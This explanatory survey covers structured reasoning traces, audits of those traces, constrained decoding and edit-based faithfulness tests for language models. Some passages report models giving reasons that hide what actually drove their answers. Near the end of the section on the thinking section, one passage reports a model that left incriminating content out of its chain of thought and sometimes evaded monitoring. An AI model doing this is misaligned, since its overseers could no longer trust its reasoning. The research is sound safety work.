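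The general test for modularity follows the same procedure and compares the new traces with the originals on accuracy, number of steps, and sequence of step names. Having the model regenerate the end of a trace could change it even if the forced output had no effect, so when the researchers found a change, they ran a control in which they cut the trace at the same point and let the model continue without altering anything.

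The tests covered 25 steps across 12 language tasks, such as judging sarcasm. Three steps showed a significant change, but for one of these the control left the cause uncertain. The other two came from a task about errors in translations. Of the seven steps tested on mechanical tasks, one was clearly non-modular and another probably was, while three gave unclear results because rewriting the end of the trace may itself have affected them. Measuring accuracy never revealed a non-modular step.

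Cohen and Cohen conclude that non-modular steps are rare in the language tasks. But their test can only detect non-modular steps, not confirm that steps are modular, and it would have missed small effects because it used about 30 questions per task and corrected for many comparisons. Modularity also concerns only the output of each step, not why the model chose that step or those inputs. A hint in the prompt could therefore influence both choices and leave every step modular.

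### Wrong steps and wrong sequences

Named steps also make it easier to find where a rationale goes wrong. Cohen and Cohen read all the traces with wrong answers in their error-analysis set, about 12% of the total, and looked for the first step with an incorrect output. They found one in 78% of these traces. For example, a model that makes the local error of writing that Cazorla plays rugby will go on to decide that a touchdown is plausible.

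In the other 22%, no step had a clearly incorrect output, yet the answer was wrong. One trace runs:

```
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')        ->  'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown.')  ->  'NFL football and rugby'
consistent_sports('rugby', 'NFL football and rugby')  ->  True
```

Each line is reasonable by itself, but the third should have used "soccer" from the first as its input. Cohen and Cohen call this a non-local error. The most common kind is a value copied from the wrong place, as here, and a program could catch many of these by comparing each input with the earlier outputs. The local error would be harder for a program to catch, because recognising it requires knowledge about Cazorla.

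Cohen and Cohen suggest that non-local errors occur when the model has learned the wrong procedure from the examples. If so, they should be more common when the procedure is complicated. To measure this, they stripped the inputs and outputs from each trace, leaving only the sequence of step names, and calculated the entropy of the sequences for each task:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of traces with sequence s. A task in which every trace has the same sequence, such as counting objects, has an entropy of 0. Closing brackets, where the number of steps depends on the input, has an entropy of 4.00.

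Entropy had a correlation of 0.51 with the rate of non-local errors, while the average number of steps had almost no correlation with it (0.04). This evidence is thin because the rates are based on only about 18 traces, most of them from three tasks. The two tasks with the highest entropy, sorting words and evaluating Boolean expressions, had no non-local errors. Varied sequences seem to be a warning sign of these errors, but some varied procedures are easy to learn.

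The same breakdown suggests reasons for the format's losses. Four of the 30 Geometric Shapes traces had non-local errors, which suggests that the model had trouble learning the procedure. The Logical Deduction traces had none, and nearly all of them followed the same sequence of steps, so the lower accuracy on that task probably comes from mistakes within the steps.

### Training a model to write traces

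Program Trace Prompting needs a capable model and a long prompt for every task. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) instead trains a semi-structured reasoning model, a language model that writes traces in a Python-like form with a restricted set of step names for each task. As in Program Trace Prompting, no computer executes the traces.

The semi-structured model scored nearly ten percentage points higher than models of similar size on the kinds of task covered in training. It is unclear how much the format itself contributes, because training on the tasks could raise accuracy whatever form the rationale took. The fairest comparison is with the same model trained in the same way to write free-form rationales. The result is still more encouraging than those from prompting, where program traces lowered the accuracy of most of the smaller open models by 9 points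 or more, though the two projects used different tasks and comparisons. On medical benchmarks outside its training, the semi-structured model was competitive with specialised medical models.

More recent projects have language models extract the step names from an agent's earlier work instead of having people choose them. Kumar and colleagues collected an agent's reasoning on practice problems, had a language model label each thought with a short description such as "verify suspect alibi", merged the synonyms, and turned the most frequent labels into stubs. With the same agent choosing the steps, the average score over eight tasks rose from 0.44 with hand-designed steps to 0.54 with learned ones. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) likewise turn recurring procedures into a library of subroutines. They report higher accuracy than chain-of-thought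 in all ten combinations of model and task in their main evaluation.

Learned procedures can defeat the purpose of naming the steps. When Kumar and colleagues also had a language model write the sequence of steps as Python code, it wrote programs that solved three of the tasks without using the named steps. Some of these programs used hundreds of steps of text matching and search. Most worked well on new problems, but a reader could no longer follow the answer through the intended steps. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing such programs to future work.

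### Auditing a medical score

Medical calculations are a good example of what an audit can check. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests whether a model can work out the result of a clinical calculator from a patient's notes. Some calculators are equations, and others give a score based on which criteria the patient meets.

CURB-65, a measure of how severe a case of pneumonia is, illustrates the second type. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of at least 65. With made-up step names, a trace might read:

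```
list_rules('CURB-65')      ->  confusion, urea, breathing, pressure, age
check_rule('confusion')    ->  0
check_rule('urea')         ->  1
check_rule('breathing')    ->  1
check_rule('age')          ->  1
add_points(0, 1, 1, 1)     ->  3
```

The sum is correct and every line is easy to follow, but the model never checked the patient's blood pressure. A program with no medical knowledge can find the omission by comparing the criteria in the first line with those in the later calls. This is a structured audit, a check for a specific flaw that people chose to look for in a particular task.

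*Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* reports that structured audits are effective at flagging probable reasoning errors, but the presence or absence of a flag does not establish whether a particular answer is correct. The CURB-65 trace would give the correct score if the patient's blood pressure were normal, and a trace that checks all five criteria can still misread one. Scores with many criteria may also lead to both more skipped checks and more mistakes of other kinds. If so, adding the missing check would not always correct the answer.

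A program could also redo the arithmetic in each trace, but that would check only a small part of the task. *MedCalc-Bench* sorts errors into wrong knowledge of the formula or rules, wrong values taken from the notes, wrong computation, and others. Redoing the arithmetic would reveal only wrong computation, since a model that takes the wrong urea level from the notes can still add up its points correctly. The benchmark also accepts answers to equations within 5% of the reference value, so an answer with a small arithmetic error may still count as correct.

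Errors in the benchmark's answer key make it harder to measure how well an audit predicts wrong answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had language models recompute the answers independently and asked physicians to work out 50 of the most disputed ones. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One was a misspelt variable name that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it, so a trace that evaluated every rule would have counted as wrong for those patients. Such errors shrink the measured difference in accuracy between sound and unsound traces.

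Krohn-Grimberghe's experiments also separate the effect of giving a model the rules from the effect of telling it to set out its steps. Adding each calculator's formula or scoring rules to the prompt raised the accuracy of one model, GLM-4.6V, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Further instructions to extract the values and calculate in explicit steps raised it only to 82.0%, and slightly lowered a second model's accuracy. Krohn-Grimberghe used a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, on the remaining errors and estimates that 95% to 97% is achievable. Since the content of the rules matters far more for accuracy on these problems than the layout of the reasoning, the main argument for named steps has to be that they let people check the reasoning.

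### Unusual traces

Someone has to design a structured audit for each task and foresee the flaw. A typicality audit instead learns what a model's traces usually look like and flags the unusual ones. It uses a probability model of the sequence of step names and ignores everything else in the trace. In a simple version, the probability of each step depends only on the one before it:

p(f₁, …, fₙ) = p(f₁) · p(f₂ | f₁) · … · p(fₙ | fₙ₋₁)

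Suppose that in a large collection of traces, `list_rules` leads to `check_rule` 98% of the time and directly to `add_points` 2% of the time. A trace that goes straight from `list_rules` to `add_points` then has a factor of 0.02 where most have 0.98, so the audit flags it as unusual, even if nobody has written a rule against skipping the checks.

*Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* reports that, for the semi-structured models, unusual traces were more likely to contain errors. But an audit that uses only the step names cannot detect a mistake inside a normal-looking sequence. Most of the errors Cohen and Cohen found in Sonnet 3's traces were local, and a local error such as writing "rugby" for "soccer" does not change the sequence of names. The CURB-65 example would also be hard for a typicality audit, because four checks in a row look much like five unless the model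 tracks which score is being calculated.

The method can also miss an error that the model makes every time, such as omitting the same criterion, because the resulting traces look typical. It may flag a correct trace because the case was strange and the trace is therefore rare. The method therefore depends on the model being right often enough, and consistent enough, for unusual traces to suggest errors.

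*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses checks to repair a model's reasoning as well as to flag errors. A language model first translates a free-form rationale into four types of step: COMPUTE for calculations, ASSUME for facts taken from the problem, DEDUCE for logical inferences and CONCLUDE for the answer. Each step lists the earlier claims it depends on. A program then checks that these claims exist, repeats the calculations and tests any constraints it can evaluate, such as a rule that a robot must avoid certain squares. If step 12 computes 42 but records x as 35, the program reports the mismatch to the original model, which revises its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues report higher accuracy than standard prompting on competition maths, robot planning and questions about family relationships, without any training.

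Translation can also hide errors, because the model may correct a faulty argument as it translates. Zhong and colleagues therefore have one language model extract the facts and constraints from the problem before another translates the rationale. The first model never sees the rationale, so it cannot drop a constraint to make the reasoning look valid. A program still cannot check every inference. Each DEDUCE step must follow one of a few patterns, such as "if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C", but one permitted pattern is an unstructured fallback, and another language model has to judge whether steps of that kind make sense.

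### Passing an audit without being faithful

A model can pass an audit and still reason wrongly, because no audit looks for every flaw. Checking for more flaws would help detect invalid reasoning, but it would not establish whether the trace is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a doctor mentions in the prompt that the patient's CURB-65 score is probably 3. The model could settle on 3 for that reason, then write a trace that lists all five criteria, gives a point for three of them and adds them up correctly. Both kinds of audit would pass this trace, because it has no missing rules or arithmetic errors and its sequence of steps is typical, even though the doctor's remark produced the answer. The models that Chua and Evans tested did something similar in free text when they followed a professor's suggestion but gave other reasons for their answers. Naming the steps does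 not prevent this if the model writes the outputs itself. Cohen and Cohen's broken `consistent_sports` step is direct evidence that a well-formed trace can misrepresent what the model used, because the step's output depended on a sport that was not among its inputs.

Comparing a trace with the material it describes makes this kind of invention harder. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) makes this comparison for models that look for security flaws in software. The model lists the relevant operations in the code and then traces what happens to the variables. The audit compares the list with the code, looks for steps that rely on code that could never run, and uses a language model to find unsupported assumptions. Its version of the skipped-rule check flags a trace that follows a variable but leaves out one of the operations on it. To avoid false alarms, this check ignores variables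 that the trace never mentions, so a model can avoid being flagged by leaving out a variable altogether.

This type of audit would catch a CURB-65 trace that awarded a point for high urea when the notes gave a normal level. It would pass any trace that matched the notes, regardless of what had led the model to its answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) goes a step further by removing the evidence. Its traces consist of claims, each with references to the passages that support it and, optionally, a confidence o. A separate verifier model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the text, first with the cited passages blacked out (p₀) and then with the full text (p₁). The audit compares two quantities:

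needed = D(o ‖ p₀)  and  supplied = D(p₁ ‖ p₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. If a model claims 90% confidence, and the verifier's estimate rises from 50% without the passages to only 60% with them, the claim needs about 0.53 bits of evidence and the passages supply about 0.03. The audit flags the step because the passages do not justify the stated confidence.

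This can expose a citation that adds no support for the claim. But both probabilities come from the verifier, so they measure whether the passages support the claim by the verifier's assessment, and the model that wrote the claim may have had a different reason for it. Finding out what that model relied on requires changing its trace and having it continue from there, as Cohen and Cohen did when they replaced the output of a single step.

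## Enforcing a schema during generation

Prompting or training can make a model likely to follow a format, but it can still leave out a step or write words where a number belongs. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would break the format. A schema usually defines the format by specifying the fields an output must contain, their types and their order. Most schemas describe output in JSON, a standard notation for data in named fields that other software can read directly.

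### Masking illegal tokens

Suppose a schema for the problem about Maya's pens has a field called `pens_left`, which must hold a whole number. The model has just written the field's name and computes these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| twenty | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 28 | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
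| unknown | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The decoding program masks the two illegal tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. It then renormalizes the other two, dividing each by their total of 0.40 so that they add up to 1, and picks a token as usual. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

p_G(xₜ | x₍<t₎) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · 1[xₜ is valid under G]

where G is the grammar, the set of rules for well-formed output, and the last factor is 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The model's own calculation stays the same, so 28 is still three times as likely as 27. Both are whole numbers, and the mask does nothing to favor the right one.

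Software such as XGrammar converts the schema into rules before generation starts so that it can find the legal tokens quickly. It then tracks how far the output has got, using a stack to record which brackets are still open. According to *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM*, a practitioner's guide, XGrammar can check about 99% of tokens in advance, so masking adds very little time.

Masking one token at a time can distort the model's output probabilities. Suppose a field accepts only "eligible" or "not eligible". Without a mask, the model would write "not sure" with probability 0.54, "eligible" with probability 0.40 and "not eligible" with probability 0.06, so it starts with "not" 60% of the time. The mask allows "not" but then blocks "sure", leaving "eligible" as the only way to continue. The output is therefore "not eligible" 60% of the time, even though that was the least likely of the three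 answers without the mask. Grammar-aligned decoding tries to renormalize over complete outputs, which would reduce the probability of "not eligible" to 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%. Doing this exactly is impractical for real grammars, so existing methods approximate it.

### The order of the fields

A model fills in fields in the order it writes them, so the position of the answer matters. Here are two possible schemas for CURB-65, the pneumonia score:

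```
A:  score, explanation
B:  confusion, urea, breathing, pressure, age, score
```

Under schema A, the model writes the score before the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the score, and the model writes it with the score already in context. Under schema B, the model writes the five criteria first, so they can affect the score, although they may not. Schema B also prevents the error in the earlier CURB-65 trace, which skipped the blood pressure check, because the model must write something in the `pressure` field before it writes the score.

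These guarantees depend on whether fields must appear in their declared order. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* explains that they must by default. If developers allow any order, the software stops tracking which fields have appeared, so it would accept an output that repeats one required field and omits another.

### Schema-guided reasoning in practice

In schema-guided reasoning, which Rinat Abdullin described in 2024, developers write the steps they want the model to take as fields in a schema, put the analysis before the decision, and enforce the schema with constrained decoding. *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM* describes three patterns. A cascade is a fixed sequence, such as a summary of a job candidate, a rating from 1 to 10, and a choice of "hire", "reject" or "hold". Routing makes the model choose one of several branches, each with its own fields. A cycle makes the model produce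 a list of limited length, such as two to four risk factors. A minimum length can keep the model from stopping too soon, but it also makes the model write a second risk factor when there is only one.

The guide's main example is an assistant that offers discounts to customers who threaten to leave. Its schema has separate fields for a customer analysis, a sale analysis, a profit calculation, the largest allowable discount and a message to the customer. In the sample run, the model calculates a profit of $40 on a $200 cart and allows a discount of 15%, or $30. Because the calculation has its own field, a manager can read it and software can compare it with a correct one.

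However, the schema only requires the discount to be a number. The instruction not to exceed the profit margin is in the field's description, which the model may not follow, as with any other instruction. A discount of 50% would also have been valid. The guide mentions a commonly reported accuracy gain of 5% to 10% but gives no supporting data.

### Attentive Reasoning Queries

In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) report measurements for a similar method. They work on Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. A business using Parlant writes guidelines of the form "When X, then Y", and the agent has to decide which ones apply at each point in a conversation, which can be difficult. When a customer orders a pizza, for example, a guideline to offer a two-for-one deal should apply once, but one never to recommend pineapple should apply throughout the order.

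Attentive Reasoning Queries are questions that the model answers in the fields of a JSON object before it makes a decision. For each guideline, the model restates the condition, explains whether it holds, and states whether the agent has already taken the action. It then decides whether the action needs repeating and scores the guideline's relevance from 1 to 10. Parlant activates guidelines that score 6 or more, but if the agent has already taken the action, the field on repeating it must also be "true". Some field names are instructions, such as one to capitalize words from the guideline in the model's explanations, which has its value already set to true.

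The researchers tested GPT-4o on 87 scenarios, running each one five times. Some scenarios tested only the choice of guidelines, and the others tested the whole system. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Reasoning before the output | Choosing guidelines | Whole system | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.43 | 85.31 | 81.54 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.87 | 87.81 | 86.05 |
| Attentive Reasoning Queries | 84.24 | 92.19 | 90.17 |

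The queries beat chain-of-thought by about four points, or fewer than four of the 87 scenarios. The scenarios that only the queries passed mostly involved deciding whether to apply a guideline again or avoiding offers of nonexistent services. The queries used 29% fewer output tokens than chain-of-thought for choosing guidelines, but about three times as many for choosing tools.

It is hard to attribute the gain to the structure alone. The prompts for all three methods included examples, but only the examples for the queries showed worked reasoning. Karov and colleagues also used their own framework and scenarios, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing on scenarios not used to develop it. They suggest that it works because the model repeats the relevant instructions just before using them, but they did not test this. They request the JSON fields in the prompt, and the paper does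 not describe any token masking, so the results are better evidence for well-chosen questions than for enforcing a schema.

### The dispute over accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the debate about whether format constraints reduce accuracy. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Tam and colleagues found that instructions to use formats such as JSON and XML significantly reduced reasoning performance, and that stricter constraints caused larger drops.

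Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, found errors in those experiments. In a task about people swapping partners or objects, two versions of the prompt told the model to choose from four options and then listed seven. Some of the worked examples, such as "The Norwegian man was boring" with the answer "race", came from an unrelated task. The wording of the format instructions also varied between tasks when it should have stayed the same.

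The method of extracting answers from free text matters even more. When software looked for the phrase "answer is:", Qwen3-4B scored 62.7% on grade-school maths with free text and 86.5% with constrained decoding. When a larger model extracted the answers from the same free text, the score was 86.9%, and the apparent benefit of constrained decoding disappeared. Extraction by a model can also distort results. In Tam and colleagues' experiments on joining the last letters of words, the extracting model sometimes removed stray hyphens, which turned wrong answers into right ones.

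Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models problems in maths, science and logic, and averaged the results over four formats. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it through masking. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

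They suggest that the request changes how much reasoning the model writes. The formatted output was shorter than the free text in 71% of cases, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results of their remedies. Letting a model answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two. Letting it think before writing the formatted output improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11.

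Output formats do not always reduce accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format, and Grok and GPT did better on logic puzzles. *Capacity, Not Format* also cites a 2026 causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Smaller open models do seem to lose accuracy when their reasoning has to fit inside the format, but the early results are a poor guide to how much newer models lose.

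### Leaving the reasoning free

Two methods relax the constraint during reasoning. One is CRANE, which Banerjee and colleagues introduced in 2025. To justify leaving room to reason, they proved that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable in a fixed number of sequential stages regardless of input length. CRANE lets the model write freely until it produces an opening delimiter («), constrains the text until the closing one (»), and then lifts the constraint. The model can switch several times in one solution, so parts of the reasoning, such as formulas, must also follow the grammar.

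On maths problems with variables in place of numbers, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than chain-of-thought on eight models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CRANE's grammar leaves out some useful operations, including rounding to the nearest whole number.

The In-Writing method leaves the reasoning unconstrained and constrains only the final answer. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, then the decoder starts masking invalid tokens and the model fills in a short JSON object. Using an opening brace as the trigger can cut the reasoning short, because a brace can appear in the middle of a calculation. With Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school maths, accuracy was 61.9% when either a brace or the end-of-text token could be the trigger, and 93.4% when only the end-of-text token could. The JSON adds about 5 to 20 tokens.

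The next table compares this version with constrained decoding of the whole output, in which the model writes its reasoning in one JSON field and its answer in another. Each cell gives the accuracy of full constraint, then that of In-Writing, averaged over nine wordings of the prompt:

| Model | Grade-school maths | Joining last letters | Tracking swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 48.9 / 77.9 | 28.0 / 70.3 | 15.7 / 39.2 |
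| Gemma2-9B | 84.2 / 86.9 | 39.0 / 58.4 | 50.5 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 / 91.8 | 78.4 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 / 93.4 | 77.0 / 91.7 | 92.7 / 95.1 |

In-Writing usually does better, but the gap is often small for the newer models. Its lead over CRANE is larger but less certain. On the problems with variables, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 69% with In-Writing and 39% with CRANE. But Nguyen and colleagues graded their own outputs by hand, ignoring some differences between division and rounding operators, and took CRANE's scores from its original paper. Some of the 30-point difference may come from the more lenient grading.

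### Valid form, wrong content

Constrained decoding guarantees that the output matches the schema only if the model finishes generating it. A model can still reach the token limit before completing its JSON, which may be why some constrained outputs in Lee and colleagues' experiments were invalid.

An output can follow the schema and still contain no reasoning. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another format with named fields, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition maths fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

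The answer field can also contradict the reasoning above it. In one In-Writing output, the model concluded that a pension was $52,500 but entered "52" as its final answer. In another, it concluded that the answer was 0 but entered "30". All four numbers were wrong, but both outputs were valid JSON.

A schema can limit each field to sensible values, such as a CURB-65 score from 0 to 5. But it ordinarily does not require the score to equal the sum of the criteria above it, or the urea value to match the patient's notes. The model could write 0 for blood pressure without using the reading. Like the format rewards for tagged stages, the constraint ensures that the part is present but not that it is accurate.

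### A second account of the reasoning

Reasoning models make schemas harder to interpret because they usually write a free-form rationale first, in a separate thinking section. One recipe in XGrammar's documentation allows any text in that section and constrains only what follows. The model can therefore settle on an answer while thinking and then fill in the schema to match, in which case the structured rationale is a second account of earlier reasoning.

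Lee and colleagues' results suggest that requesting a format changes the thinking very little. The amount of thinking depended mostly on the question and was similar with and without a required format. Sentences that mentioned the format made up about 3% of the thinking or less. This helps explain why letting the model think first restores accuracy, but it also means the schema has little control over the reasoning that probably matters most.

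Asking the model to use the format in its thinking does not work well either. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with an instruction about how to write their reasoning. None of the models followed the instruction to think in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON 75% of the time when the instruction applied to its visible response. Across all six types of instruction, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their thinking and 57.3% of the time in their responses. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on examples of compliant reasoning raised its overall compliance rate only from 11% to 27%.

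Later tests used simpler instructions, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding a word. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, frontier models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their thinking that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as solving a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome".

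More recent results vary widely. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) measured average compliance with eight such instructions at about 8% for Qwen3-32B, 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 50% for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither test included JSON, so it is unclear whether these models could follow a schema while thinking.

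Researchers disagree about whether models should be able to follow instructions in their thinking. Kwon and colleagues want this ability because software could then check the steps. OpenAI regards low compliance as reassuring, since a model that cannot reshape its thinking on request may also be unable to hide misbehavior from a monitor. Astra's behavior gives some support to that concern. It was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its thinking, and it sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

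## Testing whether the answer follows an edited structure

A schema can make a model fill in all five CURB-65 criteria before it gives a score, but it cannot make the model use them. Editing a criterion, as researchers have done with steps in free-form rationales, can show whether the score depends on it. This matters for schema-guided reasoning because separate fields are supposed to let people steer the decision by correcting the reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov et al., 2026) tested twelve models and found that they often failed to update a decision after an edit, even when their first decision had agreed with the structure they wrote.

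### Edits with one right answer

Somov and colleagues treat the problem as one of causal mediation. An input X, such as a student's exam answer, can influence the model's decision Y both through the intermediate structure M, such as a completed grading checklist, and directly, since the model can still read X while it writes Y. Agreement between Y and M doesn't show which path produced the decision, because a model that reads the exam answer carefully will tend to fill in the checklist correctly and give the right grade even if it never uses the checklist to decide the grade. Replacing M with an edited version M*, while keeping X unchanged, separates the two paths. A decision that depends on M should change to fit M*, while one that comes directly from X should stay the same.

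With free text, it is often unclear exactly which answer a corrupted paragraph ought to produce. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing four datasets in which a deterministic function, C, turns any structure into a decision:

| Dataset | Task | Structure the model writes | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | True or False for each rubric item | Counts the items marked True |
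| AVeriTeC | Check a claim against evidence | Yes or no to questions about the claim | Turns the answers into Supported or Refuted |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A query in a small formal language | Runs the query on the table |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a Python function returns | The variables' values at each line | Derives the return value from those values |

The model first writes a structure and a decision. If the structure is right, the researchers change one part to make it wrong (a counterfactual edit). If the structure is wrong, they replace it with the reference version (a correction). They then place the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, followed by a label such as "Final grade", and the model writes only the decision.

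In one RiceChem example, a student explains why removing each successive electron from a silicon atom takes more energy. The model marked seven of eight rubric items True and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to False, the grade correctly fell to 6. For another student, the model marked four items True but gave a grade of 6, so it had not followed its own checklist even before the edit. (The paper's commentary mistakenly treats that checklist as worth 6.) When the researchers replaced it with the reference checklist, which had two items marked True, the model gave a 2.

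### Calculating the scores

Let m̂ᵢ be the structure the model writes for problem i and ŷᵢ its decision. After the edit, the structure is mᵢ* and the new decision is ŷᵢ*. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The two main scores over N problems are:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = C(m̂ᵢ)]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = C(m̂ᵢ) and ŷᵢ* = C(mᵢ*)]

F_ID is the share of problems on which the decision matches the model's own structure. F_Strong is the share on which it does so and the new decision also matches the edited structure. Neither score depends on whether the first decision was correct. Here is an invented set of ten graded answers:

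| Student | Items marked True | First grade | Items True after edit | Second grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The first grade matches the checklist for students 1 to 8 out of 10, so F_ID is 0.8. The model kept its old grade for students 7 and 8 after the edit, so only six students match both times and F_Strong is 0.6, which is 0.2 lower. F_Strong requires both matches to exclude cases like student 9, where the model gave a 5 each time and the second 5 matched the edited checklist only by luck.

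The double requirement also makes the gap harder to interpret. F_Strong can never be higher than F_ID, and any mistake after the edit can lower it, even if mistakes are no more common than before. In the invented set, the grade matches the checklist eight times before the edits and seven times after them, a loss of one match, but the gap corresponds to a loss of two. Somov and colleagues also report F_OOD, the share of matches after the edit, whether or not the grade matched before it. F_OOD is 0.7 here, and comparing it with F_ID better shows how much the edit itself disrupted the model.

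### Results for twelve models

On RiceChem, the twelve models averaged 0.63 on F_ID and 0.46 on F_Strong, a gap of about 18 points. The average gaps on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval were over 20 points. The gap on TabFact was smaller, but most of the smaller models there rarely matched even their own queries. Each cell below gives F_ID, then F_OOD, then F_Strong:

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | CRUXEval |
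|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.13 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 / 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.16 / 0.15 |

Larger models generally did better on the grading checklists. They also matched the edited checklists almost as often as their own, with an average F_OOD of 0.58 against an F_ID of 0.63. Much of the 18-point gap on RiceChem therefore comes from models making mistakes on different answers before and after the edit, so the gap is only weak evidence that they resist editing.

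The code traces are much stronger evidence. Qwen3-235B's return value fitted its own trace 74% of the time but fitted the edited trace only 16% of the time, less often than the smallest Qwen model's did. Somov and colleagues attribute this to capable models working out the return value from the function's source code and bypassing the trace. If so, a better model is harder to steer through its trace because it needs the trace less. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

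Models also followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. However, the researchers made counterfactual edits only where the model had written a correct structure, and corrections only where it had not, so the corrections probably involved harder problems. The gap may therefore overstate how difficult it is to fix a model's mistakes by editing its checklist.

### Passing the structure to a tool

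The most effective remedy was to have an external tool, rather than the model, compute the decision C from the structure the model passes to it. For RiceChem, the model copies its True and False values into a list, and the tool counts them. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and dataset. It remained at 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B on RiceChem because small models often failed to write a correct tool call.

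The size of the improvement is less certain than the final gap, because the reported starting points differ. Qwen-3 8B's starting gap on AVeriTeC is 0.63 in the tool comparison, but its scores in the main results differ by 0.41.

Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original failure occurred because models had trouble applying C themselves. For CRUXEval they conclude nearly the opposite, that the models could do the calculation but bypassed the trace. The tool experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a tool call removes both the calculation and the chance to answer from the input. A model that cannot count eight items and a model that ignores the checklist would both improve. A better test would show the model only the edited checklist, without the student's answer, and ask for the total. If the model could add up the items then but not when the student's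 answer was present, inability to count would not explain the failure.

Each explanation has some independent support. Qwen-3 1.7B was probably miscounting, because its grade matched its own checklist only 44% of the time even when there was no edit to resist. It also has to give its grade straight after the label, with no room to count in writing. Qwen3-235B's results on code are harder to explain that way, because its return value often matched its own trace.

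The tool also lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets:

| Average accuracy | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Tool decides | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

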